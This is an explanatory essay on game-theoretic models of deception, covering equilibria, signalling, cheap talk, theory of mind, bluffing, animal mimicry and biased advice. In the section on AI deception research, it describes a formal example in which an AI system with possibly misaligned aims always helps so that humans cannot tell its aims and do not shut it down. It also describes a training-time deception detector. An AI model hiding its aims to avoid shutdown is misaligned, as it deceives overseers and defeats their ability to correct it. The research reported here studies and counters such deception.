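# Strategic reasoning in game theory: how modelling other agents makes deception possible, and what it predicts about AI agents

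## Games, best replies and beliefs about other players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' actions as well as their own. Economists, biologists and political scientists apply it to bargaining, animal signals and war, and computer scientists apply it to programs that bid, negotiate or play against one another. Strategic reasoning means working out what the others will probably do, bearing in mind that they are doing the same, and choosing accordingly. Deception is one use of this skill, because an agent that wants to mislead someone needs some idea of how that person or program will interpret its words and actions. Game theory provides exact ways to write such an idea down.

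In game theory, a game has players, who may be people, firms, animals or programs. Each player has a set of possible actions, and a strategy is a full plan for choosing among them in every situation the player might face. Every combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and each player gives each outcome a number, called a payoff, that ranks how good it is for that player. Payoffs need not represent money or selfish interests. If a player cares about a friend, the player's payoffs already include the friend's welfare. Under uncertainty, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

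### Two small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects, Ann and Bob, sit in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or defect by informing on them. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes the others will do. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her best response whatever she believes Bob will do, and the same is true for Bob.

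A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by changing course alone. Going through the four cells finds it. Mutual cooperation fails, because either player can move from 3 to 5. Where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can move from 0 to 1. Only mutual defection survives, and it is the one cell that leaves both players worse off than some other cell would. So "equilibrium" is no term of praise. (The sum changes when the same two players meet again and again and can answer today's defection tomorrow.)

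Ann could solve that game without any beliefs about Bob, which is fairly unusual. Matching pennies is more typical. Both players show a coin at the same moment. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ann shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In this game, each player's best choice depends entirely on what they expect the other to do. Ann wants to show whatever Bob shows and Bob wants the opposite, so in every cell one of them would do better by switching, and no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans that choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Bob shows heads with probability *q*. Heads then gives Ann an expected payoff of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, and tails gives her 1 − 2*q*. If *q*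 is above one half, she should always show heads, but then Bob should always show tails, which contradicts the assumption that *q* is above one half. A *q* below one half leads to a similar contradiction. That leaves *q* = ½, where Ann's two expected payoffs are both zero and she has no reason to prefer either choice. The same reasoning with Bob's payoffs shows that Ann must also show heads with probability ½. The other player's payoffs therefore determine each player's probabilities. Bob mixes half and half because Ann could exploit any other mixture.

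Theorists disagree about what the odds describe. On the older reading, players actually randomise to hide their choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces this view to von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, and notes that it suits games of pure opposition better than games in which players would gladly reveal their choice. On the newer reading, each player picks a coin, and the "half" in Bob's strategy describes Ann's uncertainty about which one he picked.

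### When one player knows more

In both games so far, the players know everything about the game except each other's choices. Deception usually also requires one player to know something the other doesn't. Game theorists call a player's private knowledge, about itself or the world, its type. In the simplest case, a sender who knows its own type sends a message, and a receiver sees the message and then acts.

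*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a numerical example in which a firm, Rayco, wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco initially thinks high and low ability are equally likely. In each pair of payoffs, Sally's is listed first.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
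| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally can tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her, because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too. Her words are cheap talk, which means that they bind no one and that sending them does not itself change either side's payoff. They still affect what both sides end up with, since Rayco acts on them. Farrell and Rabin then change one payoff. The demanding job now pays better, so a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from it. She would now like Rayco to think she is able whether or not she is, so Rayco can no longer rely on her claim.

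How much force, exactly, is a question for Bayes' rule, which sets out how a belief should change on new evidence. Suppose an able Sally always says "my ability is high", and a less able one says it half the time. Among 100 such applicants, 50 are able and all of them make the claim; of the other 50, 25 make it. Rayco, hearing the claim, should think

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

that she is able. In words: take the chance that an able applicant exists and speaks this way, and divide it by the chance of hearing the claim from anyone. Two thirds is up from one half, but Rayco still does better with the undemanding job, which has an expected payoff of 1 (a one-third chance of 3) against 2/3 for the demanding one. Its belief would have to pass three quarters before the claim changed its decision. And if the claim ever did win the demanding job, every low-ability Sally would start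 making it, which would push the belief back down to one half. Talk alone cannot help the able Sally here.

A costly signal can sometimes be credible even when some senders would like to lie. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, contrasts a doctor's framed diploma, where misrepresentation carries heavy penalties, with a telephone message, which anybody can leave and which can have any content. The standard model is Michael Spence's account of education. In the version that Wolitzky (2024) teaches in *Lecture 3*, employers pay workers what they expect them to produce, and schooling costs a worker its length divided by his or her ability. Schooling teaches nothing. Suppose there are two types of worker, with abilities 1 and 2, and each produces an amount equal to his or her ability. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least one unit of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the less able worker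 gains nothing by getting that unit, because the wage of 2 minus the cost of 1 leaves the same 1 that he or she would earn without it. The abler worker's cost is only 0.5, which leaves 1.5. Schooling can separate the two types because it costs more for the type that would like to lie.

Sobel calls an equilibrium like this separating, because each type sends a different signal and the receiver learns the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. The education game also has pooling equilibria. If the two types of worker are equally common and nobody goes to school, everyone earns 1.5. The abler workers are no worse off than in the separating equilibrium, where they kept 1.5 after paying for school, and the weaker workers are better off.

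The pooling holds only if employers treat a worker who does get a little schooling as one of the weaker kind. That belief is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the formula gives zero divided by zero for a message that never occurs in equilibrium and so doesn't restrict what employers may believe.

Game theorists therefore use a definition that also covers unexpected messages. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and they respond optimally to some belief even after a message that nobody was supposed to send. The requirement to respond optimally removes empty threats. In an example from Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, one player avoids a move only because the other plans a reply that would hurt the first player but would also be a poor choice for the second. Since the first player never makes the move,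 the second never has to carry out the plan, so the plan can be part of a plain equilibrium but not a perfect Bayesian one. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium still places few restrictions on beliefs after unexpected messages, which Wolitzky gives as the reason signalling games often have a great many equilibria.

### What equilibrium assumes about minds

Crawford (2019) points out in *Deceived while Rational* that equilibrium combines the rationality of each decision with a "far stronger assumption", that the players' beliefs about one another are coordinated. Rationality alone excludes very little. In matching pennies, Ann can show heads because she expects heads from Bob. She can expect heads because she thinks he expects tails from her, and she can explain that expectation by another belief of his about her, and so on without end. Similar reasoning supports tails. Both choices remain open even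 under common knowledge of rationality, which means that all players are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on.

Rational players can also be wrong about each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ann and Bob get 2 each if both pick the better of two options, 1 each if both pick the worse, and nothing if they differ. If Ann is certain that Bob will pick the worse option, and Bob is certain that Ann will pick the better one, then Ann picks the worse and Bob picks the better. Each has made the best reply to a mistaken belief, and both get nothing.

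Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, gave the standard answer to what players would have to know for equilibrium to follow. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition. Their theorems deal with players who have only conjectures, meaning probabilities, about the others' choices.

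For two players, the conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. If Bob thinks Ann might take some action, that action must be a best response to her conjecture about him, because he knows her payoffs, her conjecture and that she is rational. The same reasoning applies to Ann's conjecture about Bob, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium. The result does not require common knowledge, which surprised game theorists because many of them, including Aumann and Brandenburger in their earlier writing, had assumed that it did. The equilibrium is in the players' conjectures and does not determine their actions. In matching pennies, each player expects the other to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and any combination of heads and tails can still occur.

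With three or more players, the conditions for equilibrium are stricter. The players must still know the payoffs and that the others are rational, but their conjectures must now be common knowledge, and they must share a common prior, meaning that any difference between their probabilities comes from a difference in information. One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows how equilibrium can fail when these conditions aren't all met. Two players play matching pennies while a third, Matt, chooses between two bets. One pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ, and the other pays a sure 2. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the risky bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the sure 2. But Matt may believe that each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails and that the two are linked, so that they match three times in four. The risky bet is then worth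 2.25, and he takes it. All three players are rational and know that the others are, they know each other's conjectures, and any two of them agree about the third, but the result is not an equilibrium.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck. They still seem demanding for ordinary life, because they require people to know what others expect. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, though they don't want to make too much of it. People are more likely to learn what others expect from experience. Crawford (2014), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that equilibrium is a safe assumption where players can learn over time, only the long run matters, and the learning does not affect which equilibrium they reach. In a game they have never played before,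 people would have to reach equilibrium by reasoning alone. In many games that reasoning is too complicated for this to be believable, and someone able to do it may doubt that the others can. These problems motivate rival models such as level-k reasoning, in which players think only a few steps ahead.

The assumption limits deception. In equilibrium, the receiver already knows the sender's strategy, including how often each type lies, so the sender can leave the receiver with a false belief about a particular case but not about the strategy itself.

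### Theory of mind

All these models depend on players having an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in work on whether a chimpanzee understands human purposes, wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, to itself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour. They distinguished it from empathy, by which they meant the simpler skill of working out what one would do oneself in the other's place. The difference matters in games because a player who asks "what would I do in Rayco's position?" gets the wrong answer if they forget that Rayco does not know Sally's ability.

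Attributions can be nested, and the order of theory of mind is the depth of nesting. "Bob believes I will show heads" is first order. Ann can infer from it that Bob will show tails, so she should show tails too. "Bob believes that I believe he will show tails" is second order. Bob now expects Ann to show tails and will show heads to avoid a match, so she should show heads. The rules of the game don't determine where this reasoning should stop. Equilibrium analysis avoids the problem by looking for a set of expectations that further reasoning would leave unchanged, but a real player has to stop somewhere. Premack and Woodruff suggested that the human limit is low, remarking that about four steps of nesting make people uncomfortable.

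Even players who mean each other no harm need to predict each other's behaviour, as a driver and a pedestrian do when both want to avoid a collision. Crawford observes that once children see other people as independent decision makers, adults have to teach them to look both ways on one-way streets, since children seem to count on drivers behaving rationally. In *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond (2018) describe the pedestrian's decision, where whether he steps out depends on whether he believes the driver has seen him.

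Players who fully share a goal also need beliefs about each other. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, simulated pairs of agents in which a sender had to communicate a goal to a receiver without a common language. First-order and second-order theory of mind could help the pairs agree on a working code sooner, but the benefit depended on whether the agent was the sender or the receiver, and in some cases the agents cooperated better when they reasoned at a lower order.

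## What counts as lying and as deceiving in a game

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) separates lying from deceiving, which everyday English treats as nearly the same thing, and separates both from the harm or profit that may follow. Sobel uses the setting in which Sally met Rayco, and calls what the sender privately knows the "state".

### Lies

Some messages have an accepted meaning, which picks out one or more possible states. Such a message is a lie if the sender believes that the actual state is not one of them. If a pupil knows she scored 40 out of 50 in an exam, "I got 45" is a lie. "I got more than 30" is true, but it isn't the whole truth. Sobel uses that phrase only for a message that names the actual state and no other.

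This definition does not depend on the receiver. Anyone who knows the pupil's score, what the pupil believes and what the words mean can tell that "I got 45" is a lie, even if nobody heard or believed it. Lying therefore requires a shared language, but the speaker does not need to predict how the receiver will react.

Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt and Michael Lynch, count a statement as a lie only if the speaker also means to deceive. Irony would then not be lying, whereas on Sobel's definition ironic remarks are usually lies. To support the simpler definition, Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who gave people eight stories covering every combination of three features: whether the statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether the speaker intends to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the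 speaker's belief mattered most.

### Deception

Whether a message deceives depends on what the receiver believes after hearing it. A sender who wants to deceive has to predict that belief, so Sobel holds that deception, unlike lying, requires a theory of mind.

Write *μ*(*θ* | *m*) for the probability that the receiver gives to state *θ* after message *m*. Suppose *θ* is the true state. Then *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message *n*, one that leaves the true state with a probability above zero, such that

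*μ*(· | *m*) = *p* × *μ*(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and *ρ* is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In words: start with the belief that the other message would have produced, mix in a belief that is completely wrong, and the result is the belief that the actual message produces. The sender had something better to say and said this instead.

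Sobel's simplest example has two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always says B in state 1 and says either A or B in state 0. Suppose the states are equally likely and the sender says B half the time in state 0. Sally's claims to Rayco had the same proportions, so by Bayes' rule the receiver should again give state 1 a probability of two thirds after B. The sender says A only in state 0, so after A the receiver can be certain of state 0.

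Now suppose the state is 0 and the sender says B. Listing the probability of state 0 first, the receiver's belief is (1/3, 2/3). If the sender had said A, it would have been (1, 0). The formula holds with *p* = 1/3:

(1/3, 2/3) = 1/3 × (1, 0) + 2/3 × (0, 1)

So B deceives the receiver in state 0, although the receiver has made no mistake. The receiver knows how often the sender says B in each state, and when it hears B, the state is 1 two thirds of the time. In state 1, B also leaves the receiver unsure of the truth, but it isn't deceptive there, because the only other message would have convinced the receiver of the wrong state.

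The receiver can know all this and still do best by listening to the sender. If it earns 1 for each correct guess, it should guess 1 after B and 0 after A. It is then right every time in state 1 and half the time in state 0, or in 75 rounds out of 100, compared with only 50 if it ignored the sender. It is deceived in the other 25 rounds, and it can avoid this only by ignoring the sender altogether and losing the information.

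Not all economists would call this deception. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who take deceiving to mean creating false beliefs and exploiting them, and who write that such beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". They call a belief false when it conflicts with the strategies the players actually use, and a belief of two thirds does not. Sobel instead compares the belief with the actual state in that round. The arithmetic is the same either way, but Sobel's usage has the advantage of distinguishing a sender in state 0 who reveals the state by saying A from one who hides it by saying B.

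### Lies that inform and truths that mislead

Let A mean "the state is 0" and B mean "the state is 1". In the example, saying B in state 0 was both a lie and a deception. Lying and deceiving no longer coincide if the sender swaps the two messages everywhere and the receiver knows about the swap. Sobel shows that relabelling the messages of a cheap-talk equilibrium in this way always gives another equilibrium, with the same beliefs and payoffs. In state 0, the sender now says B half the time, which is a lie but makes the receiver certain of the truth. The other half of the time it says A, which is true but leaves the receiver thinking that state 1 is twice as likely as state 0.

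Letters of recommendation often work like the informative lie. Suppose candidates' real scores are 70, 75 or 80, and every referee adds ten points. All the letters contain lies, but an employer who knows the custom subtracts ten and gets the real score. This "puffery", as people in sales call it, deceives only employers who take it literally, so the same letter can inform one employer and deceive another who is new to the custom.

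A true statement can mislead. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) describes a speaker who thinks a road is very dangerous and says so to someone who distrusts the speaker, expecting that person to conclude that the road is safe. This requires second-order theory of mind, because the speaker has to predict what the listener believes about the speaker's intentions. In an earlier model of Sobel's, the deception is slower, and a hostile sender reports honestly for a while. These accurate reports make the receiver more confident in the false belief that the two of them want the same things, and the sender later exploits this confidence.

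### Damage and bluffs

Deception, as defined so far, concerns only beliefs. Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to respond in a way that gave the receiver a higher payoff in the actual state. In the guessing game, B is damaging in state 0 because the receiver guesses wrong after B and would have guessed right after A.

With other payoffs, the same deception does no harm. If a low-ability Sally claims high ability half the time, her claim leaves Rayco two thirds sure that her ability is high. Rayco offers the demanding job only if it is at least three quarters sure, so it gives her the undemanding one, as it would have if she had told the truth. A doctor may even deceive a patient for the patient's benefit by withholding the details of a terminal diagnosis.

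A bluff is, loosely, a deception that benefits the sender. Sobel formally defines it as a deception in which the sender would have acted differently if the receiver had known the state. The abler worker in Spence's education model would skip school if employers could see her ability, but she isn't bluffing, because employers learn the truth about her. Pure cheap talk can't produce a bluff in equilibrium, because the sender's words make no difference to anyone once the receiver knows the state, so the sender has no reason to prefer other words.

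A bluff requires a message that directly affects the sender's payoff, as a large bet on a weak poker hand does. In an example that Sobel takes from Kristóf Madarász, a sender earns a bonus for reporting state 1 but pays a larger penalty if the receiver checks and finds state 0. Checking costs the receiver an amount that the sender doesn't know. In equilibrium, the sender always reports state 1 when it is true and sometimes when it is false, and the receiver checks only when the cost is low. A false report in this game is a lie, a deception and a bluff, and it also damages the receiver.

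### A definition based on intention

Sobel's formula does not include the sender's reasons. Researchers who study deception by AI systems have tried definitions with and without them. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, first left them out because they thought it contentious to say that a program has beliefs or intentions. On their definition, a sender in equilibrium has an incentive to deceive a receiver about a fact if two conditions hold. The sender's strategy changes the receiver's decision in a way that would stop if the receiver could observe the fact, and the receiver would then make a different decision.

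Their main example is a game between a human and an AI system that is as likely to share the human's aims as not. The system can help people or refuse, and the human can then leave it on or shut it down. Acting on its real aims is worth 1 to the system and staying on is worth 10. In one equilibrium, the system always helps, whatever its aims. The human therefore learns nothing about those aims from the help, and leaves it on. A human who could see the system's aims would shut it down half the time.

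A later definition by Ward and others brings intention and belief back in. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if it intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it. The definition reads both mental terms off behaviour:

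- The receiver believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false.
- The sender intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for the strategy it chose, so that it would be content with another strategy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

In their war game, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if its choice suits its strength, which for a weak army means retreating. In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 2 by defending, whereas it would get 1 by retreating and being attacked. When it defends, the opponent holds back as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, so the opponent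 has a false belief. The weak army intends this result, because it would rather retreat if the opponent were certain not to attack. Its defence also counts as deception under Sobel's formula, because a retreat would have brought the opponent's belief closer to the truth.

The two definitions give different results for receivers who hedge. Suppose again that the states are 0 and 1, but the receiver can name any number between 0 and 1, with a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the true state. After B, the receiver's best answer is 2/3. It would have named 0 or 1 if it had observed the state, so its answer matches neither observation. On the definition in Sahbane and colleagues, it therefore has no false belief and no one has deceived it. On Sobel's definition, sending B in state 0 still deceives the receiver, and the receiver incurs a penalty of 4/9 that it would have avoided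 after A.

Sobel's verdict seems better here. Fallis and Lewis (2019) observe in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a signal can deceive by shifting probabilities without producing outright belief, and that a bluffing poker player may need to create only enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

The definitions also disagree in the other direction, when the sender doesn't intend to deceive. A sender might say B in state 0 only because B is easier to pronounce, and would say it however the receiver responded. The message is deceptive under Sobel's formula, although he describes deception informally as deliberate. It is not deceptive under the intention test, which probably matches ordinary usage, since most people would call such a message misleading but not deceptive.

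A program can apply a definition that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a procedure that checks a strategy for deception in every possible state and rejects deceptive strategies during training. The agent they trained this way learned the best honest strategy in the war game and one other small game. Checking every state might become impractical in larger games.

### Deceivers without a theory of mind

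Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. Biologists describe this as deception, though the female need not have any idea what the male believes. Females whose flashes attracted more males ate better and left more offspring, so over many generations natural selection fitted the flash to the male's responses.

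The philosopher Brian Skyrms, as Fallis and Lewis quote him from his book *Signals*, calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically, benefiting itself and harming the receiver. These probabilities need not refer to anything in the receiver's mind, so the definition can cover even bacteria. Artiga and Paternotte don't require a signal either. In their view, a stick insect is deceptive even though it sends no message, because its shape has the function of making a predator falsely represent it as a twig.

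These cases count against Sobel's claim that deception requires a theory of mind, at least as a claim about the sender. His formula requires a receiver whose beliefs respond to messages, but it works the same way whether the message came from foresight, habit or natural selection. The claim is more plausible for deliberate deception. A speaker who exploits a stranger's distrust to mislead him about a road can work out the trick in advance and get it right the first time, whereas the firefly's trick took generations of trial and error. The intention test in Sahbane and colleagues reflects this difference. An individual firefly with an inborn flash pattern would presumably keep flashing even if males were certain to come anyway, so she would fail the test, although selection would eventually stop favouring the flash.

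### Does a signal still deceive once receivers have adapted?

The blog post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives a numerical version of the firefly example. A male enters a new patch of forest, which may contain a mate, a predator or nothing of interest. The table shows his beliefs, assuming that mates always flash and that predators do too once mimicry has evolved.

| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
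| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, when mimicry is new | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once males have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When mimicry is new, a predator's flash lowers the probability the male assigns to the truth, that a predator is present, from 1/6 to zero. This counts as deception under Sobel's formula, Skyrms's definition and the view of Fallis and Lewis, but not under the intention test. Once males have adapted, the same flash raises that probability from 1/6 to 1/3, and the male correctly believes that he is dealing with either a mate or a predator.

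On Skyrms's definition, the flash still misleads the male, because it also raises the probability he gives to a mate being there, when there is none. Fallis and Lewis reply with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find it empty. Your probability for each of the other two rises from a third to a half. One of those two is also empty, so you now give a higher probability to a cup without the ball, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you. They conclude that the adapted male isn't misled either, and that the predator is being sneaky without deceiving him. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, finds a related fault in Skyrms's definition, which classes some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

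The shell-game argument depends on how finely one divides the states. A reader's comment under the blog post gives an example. Suppose 49% of people are good and honest, 49% are evil and honest, and 2% are evil liars, and a stranger tells you that he is good. The probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, so if he is one, you now give the exact truth a higher probability. But the probability that he is evil drops from 51% to about 4%, and you probably wanted to know whether he is evil. Similarly, if the male firefly cares only whether a mate is there, a predator's flash doubles the probability he gives to the wrong answer.

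Whether a signal counts as deceptive also depends on what the receiver's resulting belief is compared with. Fallis and Lewis compare the male's belief after the flash with his belief before it. Sobel rejects this standard, partly because it can class a message as deceptive even when the receiver would have believed the same thing whatever the sender said. He instead compares the receiver's belief with what he would have believed after a different message, so in the firefly case the answer depends on the predator's other options. If she can only flash or stay dark, the flash is not deceptive, because the male would have concluded from darkness that the patch was empty. The mating flash is deceptive if she could also have used a flash that males recognise as a predator's, since he would then have learned the truth. The drawback of Sobel's standard is that any half-truth is deceptive when the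 sender could credibly have told the whole truth, even if the half-truth leaves the receiver better informed than before. Artiga and Paternotte, like Fallis and Lewis, want to distinguish hiding the truth from deceiving.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, take another approach, based on what the flash means. They argue that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" means wolf because villagers used it to warn each other, even if a boy who cries it for fun makes false alarms more common than true ones. By the same reasoning, the flash means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate", and it is false whenever a predator sends it, however well males have adapted. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, also allows for false signals, because he takes a signal's meaning from the nearest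 equilibrium in which signals fully reveal the state.

Fallis and Lewis have since moved in this direction. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they accept that the victim of a mimic learns something true, but propose a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry still misleads and deceives the victim. Sobel's terms seem to make part of the dispute easier. If shared interests fix the meaning of the flash, a predator's flash resembles a lie because its accepted meaning is false, although a firefly has no beliefs for it to contradict. Whether the flash also deceives depends on the male's beliefs, and a male that has adapted may discount it much as an employer discounts a letter of recommendation.

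Even on their stricter 2019 view, Fallis and Lewis accept that deception can persist in equilibrium. In one of their examples, the females of an imaginary species are equally likely to be land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic. Land-dwelling and amphibious females both get a payoff of 10 from mating on the beach and 2 from mating elsewhere. A male gets 8 from mating with either type on the beach, but 10 from mating with a land-dweller on dry land or an amphibious female in the water. Land-dwelling and amphibious females signal their own type seven times in nine and each other's type twice in nine, while aquatic females always signal their own type.

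A male who sees the "land" signal assigns a probability of 7/9 to the female being land-dwelling. Dry land is then worth about 7.8 to him, so he chooses the beach, which is worth 8. He also chooses the beach after the "amphibious" signal. Nobody can gain by changing strategy. Yet when an amphibious female signals "land", the probability he assigns to the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9. Sobel's two-state example meets the same test, because saying B in state 0 lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the truth from 1/2 to 1/3.

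## Deceiving players who reason correctly: bluffs, feints and vague messages

A small poker game shows how one player can deceive another who makes no mistakes. Ann and Bob each put 1 into the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and only she sees it. She can then check or bet 1 more. If she checks, she shows the card, and she takes the pot if it wins, while Bob takes it if it loses. If she bets, Bob can fold or call. If he folds, she takes the pot without showing the card. If he calls, he adds 1, and she shows the card to settle who takes the pot. The table gives Ann's profit or loss, and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign.

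| | Ann checks | Ann bets, Bob folds | Ann bets, Bob calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning card | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Losing card | −1 | 1 | −2 |

With a winning card Ann should always bet, because she never earns less that way and earns more if Bob calls. It is harder to decide how often she should bet with a losing card. If she never does, Bob should fold whenever she bets, so she wins 1 half the time, loses 1 half the time and breaks even. If she always does, Bob learns nothing from her bets and should call every time, so she wins 2 half the time, loses 2 half the time and again breaks even.

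Suppose Ann bets with a fraction *b* of her losing cards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bet comes from a losing card is *p* = *b* / (1 + *b*). Calling gives Bob 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 on average, and folding gives him −1. The two are equal when *p* is one quarter, which makes *b* one third. If Ann bluffed more often than that, Bob would always call and her bluffs would lose money. If she bluffed less often, he would always fold, and she would want to bluff every time.

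Bob's calling rate follows from Ann's payoffs in the same way. If he calls with probability *c*, a bluff gives her −2*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − 3*c*, while checking a losing card gives her −1. These are equal when *c* is two thirds. Ann then averages 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 with a winning card and −1 with a losing card, so the game is worth (5/3 − 1) / 2 = 1/3 to her.

The profit from bluffing comes from her winning cards, which earn 5/3 instead of 1 because Bob knows that she sometimes bluffs and has to call most of her bets. With a losing card, she loses 1 on average whether she bluffs or not.

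Ann's bet lowers the probability Bob gives to her holding a losing card from one half to one quarter. If she does hold a losing card, the bet has moved his belief away from the truth, while a check would have shown him the truth, so the bet is deceptive on Sobel's definition. Bob has still reasoned perfectly, since one bet in four is a bluff, and no other way of playing would do better against Ann's strategy.

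Ann should bluff more often when her bets are larger. If she bets an amount *s* into the pot of 2, the same steps give a bluffing rate of *s* / (*s* + 2), a calling rate of 2 / (*s* + 2), and a value to Ann of *s* / (*s* + 2). With a bet of 4, twice the pot, she should bluff with two thirds of her losing cards, and the game is worth two thirds to her. Big bets work less well in real poker, because the player who makes one seldom knows who has the better hand.

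### Why biased advice is vague

Unlike Ann, who risks money when she bluffs, a speaker can send a message without risking anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can still learn from such a message when the two want slightly different things.

Suppose an engineer advises a council on how much to spend on a bridge. The right amount for the council, *t*, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 (in millions of pounds), and only the engineer knows *t*. The council's loss is the squared difference between what it spends and *t*. The engineer would like it to spend a little more, so her loss is the squared difference between what it spends and *t* + *b*, where *b* is her bias of 1/20, or £50,000.

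The council can't keep believing exact figures. If it did, she would add £50,000 to each one. A council that knew this would subtract £50,000, she would then add £100,000, and so on. Vague advice can remain credible because it rules out small exaggerations. If she can only say "low", "middle" or "high", even the smallest exaggeration may raise spending by much more than she wants. Wolitzky (2024) makes a related point in *Lecture 4*. When the state can take only a few separate values, and the gaps between them are wide enough compared with the bias, the sender can tell the exact truth because small exaggerations are impossible.

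Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form: the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was right.) Call the points that separate the intervals *c*₀ = 0, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. On hearing an interval, the council spends the amount at its midpoint. An engineer whose true figure falls exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the interval below and the one above, so the spending she wants, *c*ₙ + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

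*c*ₙ + *b* = ½ × [(*c*ₙ₋₁ + *c*ₙ)/2 + (*c*ₙ + *c*ₙ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to *c*ₙ₊₁ = 2*c*ₙ − *c*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*. In words, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*.

With a bias of 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. If there are three and the first has length *L*, then *L* + (*L* + 0.2) + (*L* + 0.4) = 1, so *L* is about 0.13 and the cuts lie at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals don't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2, more than the total of 1. The council ends up spending about £67,000, £300,000 or £733,000. The engineer is vaguest about expensive bridges, the kind she would like the council to think it has. More intervals fit when her interests are closer to the council's. Once the bias reaches a quarter of a million pounds, two intervals no longer fit and the council learns nothing.

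The vagueness hurts both sides. The council's typical error (the root mean square) is about £126,000, much less than the £289,000 it would be with no advice, but it would be only £50,000 if the council let the engineer set the budget. As Wolitzky shows, the engineer's expected loss is the council's plus a constant, so she too would be better off if she could bind herself to give exact figures.

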